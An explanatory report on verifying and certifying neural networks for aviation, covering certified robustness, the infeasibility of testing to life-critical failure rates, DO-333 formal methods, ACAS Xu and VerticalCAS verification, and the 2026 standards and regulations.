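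Worst-case analysis can be useful even without an attacker, because some accidental changes are systematic. A badly calibrated sensor adds the same error to every reading, and a scratched lens marks every picture in the same place. Once such a fault causes a wrong answer, it may keep doing so until somebody repairs it. A test that adds fresh random noise to each image would not reveal this problem, but a certificate rules it out if the fault stays within the perturbation budget.

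### What certified accuracy leaves uncertain

Certified accuracy is also an average over a sample of test images, so it has a sampling error. The CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255 was measured on 10,000 images, so it is uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points in either direction. Images from a different camera could change it much more.

How much this matters depends on whether the operator runs the verifier on every incoming image. If so, the uncertainty affects only the number of alarms. An unfamiliar camera may cause the verifier to reject most clean images, but it cannot cause a missed attack within the perturbation budget. If the designers verify only test images and deploy the network without the verifier, they have no guarantee about any new image. A certified accuracy of 95% then means that about one new image in twenty may be vulnerable or misclassified, with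 no way to tell which ones.

When a network has few inputs, designers may be able to prove a property over the entire input range instead of sampling it. Engineers at the aerospace company Collins have applied formal methods to generalisation, which is how well a network performs on data it has not seen. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* contrasts the usual statistical bounds, which hold only at a stated level of confidence, with a mathematically guaranteed bound. Such a proof still needs a definition of the right answer at every point in the input range, which an engineer may have for a physical quantity but nobody has for "contains a pedestrian".

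### Failures too rare to measure

Aviation and other life-critical fields often demand failure rates around one in a billion. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take to confirm such a rate. They considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, which gives a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. If engineers test several copies at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 10¹⁰ hours divided by the number of copies.

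| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli note that costs rarely allow more than ten copies. Even with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is ten times less strict, ten copies would have to run for more than 11,000 years. One failure is also too few for a reliable estimate.

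Fixing faults as they appear does not lower the failure rate enough. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six corrections. A system that handles ten inputs per second needs a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ to meet the one-in-a-billion limit over ten hours. Butler and Finelli extended the program's trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that rate, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

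Another common approach is to have three teams write the same program and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once per second, the probability of a wrong majority is about 10⁻⁸ per hour if failures are independent. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1%. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more coincident errors than would be expected if failures were independent. The same caution applies to combining the miss rates of several detectors.

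Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. With one input per day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. A computer can also feed stored pictures to an image classifier at high speed, but if the classifier receives ten inputs per second in service, the required rate implies about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ test images. Testing them would take 11 years even at a million images per second. Someone would also have to label every picture correctly and show that the collection resembles what the camera will see.

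A proof covers far more cases than testing can. With a budget of 2/255, each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can take up to five brightness steps, so a single certificate covers up to 5³⁰⁷² images. But the certificate does not establish a failure rate for the system. The system can still fail because the verifier had a fault, the change exceeded the budget or the label was wrong from the start, and nobody can measure those risks down to one in a billion either. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can show whether formal verification or redundant software is more effective at low or moderate reliability, but not at the level that life-critical systems need, so engineers must choose by extrapolation or by argument.

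Littlewood shares their doubts about testing, concluding in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims about reliability. Industry has not simply replaced testing with proof, however. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating systems at SIL 4, its strictest level, even though another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

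### Soundness in aviation software

DO-178C, issued in 2011, is the main standard for software in commercial aircraft. Its formal methods supplement, DO-333, accepts a method as formal analysis only if it is sound. AbsInt, a company that sells software analysers, quotes the definition in *Relation to safety standards*: "the method never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". This definition sets no limit on false alarms, and researchers who verify neural networks use "sound" in the same sense.

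DO-333 permits formal proof but does not require it. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) explains that a company may use proof for a few selected objectives or as its main evidence for many of them. Before DO-333, Airbus had to ask the authorities to approve its proofs as an alternative method. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA project, notes that applicants can now get credit for formal methods without that special justification.

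Airbus has used proof in place of some unit tests on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes down in logic what each function must do, and a tool tries to prove that the C code does so for all permitted inputs. Moy and Ledinot report that this takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it makes later changes easier to check.

Dassault's experiments are closer to the methods used on neural networks. Its engineers wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred conditions inside flight-control software, such as limits on the values passed to a function. They proved about 85% of these conditions by abstract interpretation, propagating intervals through the code and accounting for rounding, and proved the rest with theorem provers. Dassault had previously relied on engineers' manual arguments because tests were costly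 and inconclusive.

Moy and Ledinot write that abstract interpretation often produces too many false alarms. They cite the analyser Astrée as a success because its developers tailored it to a restricted kind of software. Certified training for neural networks instead adapts the network to the analysis.

This practice supports using sound proofs during development more than using them as a run-time screen. If an analyser cannot prove a condition during development, an engineer spends time on the ground finding out why, but only once. A screen in flight triggers the fallback every time it cannot prove a condition, and nobody on board can investigate. The tolerance for false alarms in DO-333 therefore does not show that an aircraft could tolerate them in flight.

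Under DO-333, a proof gives assurance only about what the formal model includes, and the applicant must justify every assumption. Engineers who verify source code must also show that the proved property still holds in the compiled program, and they must still run some tests on that program, for example for transient hardware faults. Similarly, a property proved for a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds its numbers.

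Testing has a strong record, too. Moy and Ledinot reported in 2013 that nobody had attributed a fatality to a faulty implementation of software requirements since the previous standard, DO-178B, came out in 1992. Most of that software had passed reviews and tests, not proofs. But those methods work on code that people wrote to meet stated requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that engineers cannot directly trace a trained model's inner design to a function it should perform, because that design comes from data.

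A robustness certificate does not show that a network is safe, because robustness is only one of the requirements. A network that labels every picture "clear runway" would pass every robustness test because its output never changes, but it would be wrong whenever the runway was blocked.

### What engineers have proved about collision avoidance

Networks with a few physical inputs allow more useful properties. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, and researchers trained a set of small networks to replace its large table of advice. Each network receives the distance, direction and relative heading of another aircraft, along with the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

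Engineers can state what an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network must never do. For example, it should not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. Such a property has a clear meaning for safety and covers a whole region of possible encounters, not just the neighbourhood of one test case. Ladner and colleagues report that in VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 47 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems and proved the rest. At least some of the networks therefore violate rules written for them.

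A single piece of bad advice need not cause a collision, because the system can correct it a second later. Advice that looks acceptable each time may still lead to trouble over half a minute. To determine whether the system is safe, a verifier has to analyse the network together with the aircraft's movements.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot once per second whether to climb, descend or do neither. It selects one of nine small networks based on its previous advice. The inputs are the other aircraft's relative altitude, the pilot's climb rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. The benchmark defines a near collision as the aircraft being less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

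The verifier starts with a set of possible encounters, encloses everything the networks might advise, and then encloses every position the aircraft could reach a second later. It repeats this until the aircraft have passed each other. The enclosure can grow with each second, much as it grows from layer to layer inside a network. The pilot's response adds further possibilities. After the advice "clear of conflict", the model allows three accelerations, so ten consecutive seconds of that advice allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences.

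Four tools took part in the 2026 competition for such closed-loop systems. The twelve benchmarks included this one and another in which a car must keep its distance when the vehicle ahead brakes. CORA first simulates random runs to look for violations, then uses enclosures for proof because simulation is not sound. Sasaki and colleagues observe that most verification research still examines networks in isolation, and they call reasoning about networks used in physical systems a key challenge.

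### Estimating the remaining life of a bearing

Collins Aerospace and EASA tried formal methods on a less dangerous task. Their network estimates how long a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last, and ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance. EASA's April 2023 summary of the study, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, reports that formal methods, with support from statistics, helped check data quality, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended.

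The network outputs a number rather than a class, so the verifier bounds that number instead of a margin. Suppose the network estimates that a bearing has 400 hours of life left, and a sound enclosure shows that no error within the sensors' tolerance can move the estimate outside the range from 370 to 440. A crew that replaces the bearing by 370 hours has allowed for every such error. If the true lower limit is 390, the loose enclosure makes the crew replace the bearing 20 hours earlier than necessary, which is the equivalent of a false alarm. Too high an estimate would be more serious, since the bearing might fail in service.

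The guarantee covers the network's estimate, not the bearing itself. If the training data contained no bearings with a certain defect, the network may give a stable estimate of 400 hours for a bearing that will fail after 100. This example involves no attacker, and the designers are concerned about noise and faulty sensors.

EASA concluded from the study that formal methods can help meet some of its main certification objectives for machine learning. It recommended no particular tool and named scalability as an open problem, especially for models with many inputs. The network from the study has since become a standard test case. Kaulen and colleagues list it among the benchmarks of the 2025 competition, in which both CORA and nnenum took part.

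### Standards and law in 2026

None of the four documents below requires formal proof, and they differ in how much attention they give it.

| Document | Formal proof | Run-time monitors |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance on machine learning | Permitted as evidence | Compatible with its chapter on risk mitigation |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (draft) | Discussed as a possible method | Largely a matter for system-level standards |
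| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | The main subject, for those who choose to use it | Not the main subject |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not mentioned | Detection and fail-safe plans can count as measures |

EASA is still preparing its binding rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07 of November 2025, sets general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

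Until then, EASA's concept papers are the best indication of what it expects. The version for assistance and cooperation has a chapter on risk mitigation. A monitor that switches to a conventional backup would fit there, whether it relied on a statistical detector or a certificate. The latest version, which EASA released for ten weeks of consultation, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes its approach as human-centred and risk-based.

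ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983, will be the industry's standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. The committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development in its annual report that month. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before deployment.

The draft's general approach to safety is statistical, although it includes formal methods, and two committee members discuss their use in a video (EUROCAE, 2025). SAE International & EUROCAE call the approach performance-based and equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. This reasoning is closer to that behind a measured detection rate than to that behind a one-sided guarantee.

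Two restrictions on the draft's scope help explain the choice. It excludes information security, and therefore deliberate attacks, and a separate subgroup began work on security only in 2025. It also excludes the two most critical of the five software levels. Level C, the highest it allows, corresponds to "major" failures, which aviation usually limits to about one in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers could support that rate with 300,000 hours of operation without a failure, which a hundred copies running continuously would accumulate in about four months. The argument that testing is infeasible is therefore much weaker at this rate than at one in a billion.

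ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, gives designers a methodology for choosing and applying formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The standard is voluntary, so nobody has to use these methods unless a contract or regulator requires it. It contains little guidance on measuring a statistical detector's misses and false alarms.

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to them. Under the article, backup or fail-safe plans can also contribute to robustness. The article sets no error rate and prescribes no method, so a provider could offer a detector, a certificate or both. In aviation, these requirements take effect through the sector's own rules, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as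 its response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15.

The U.S. government report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes great potential for machine learning in flight control and collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence.
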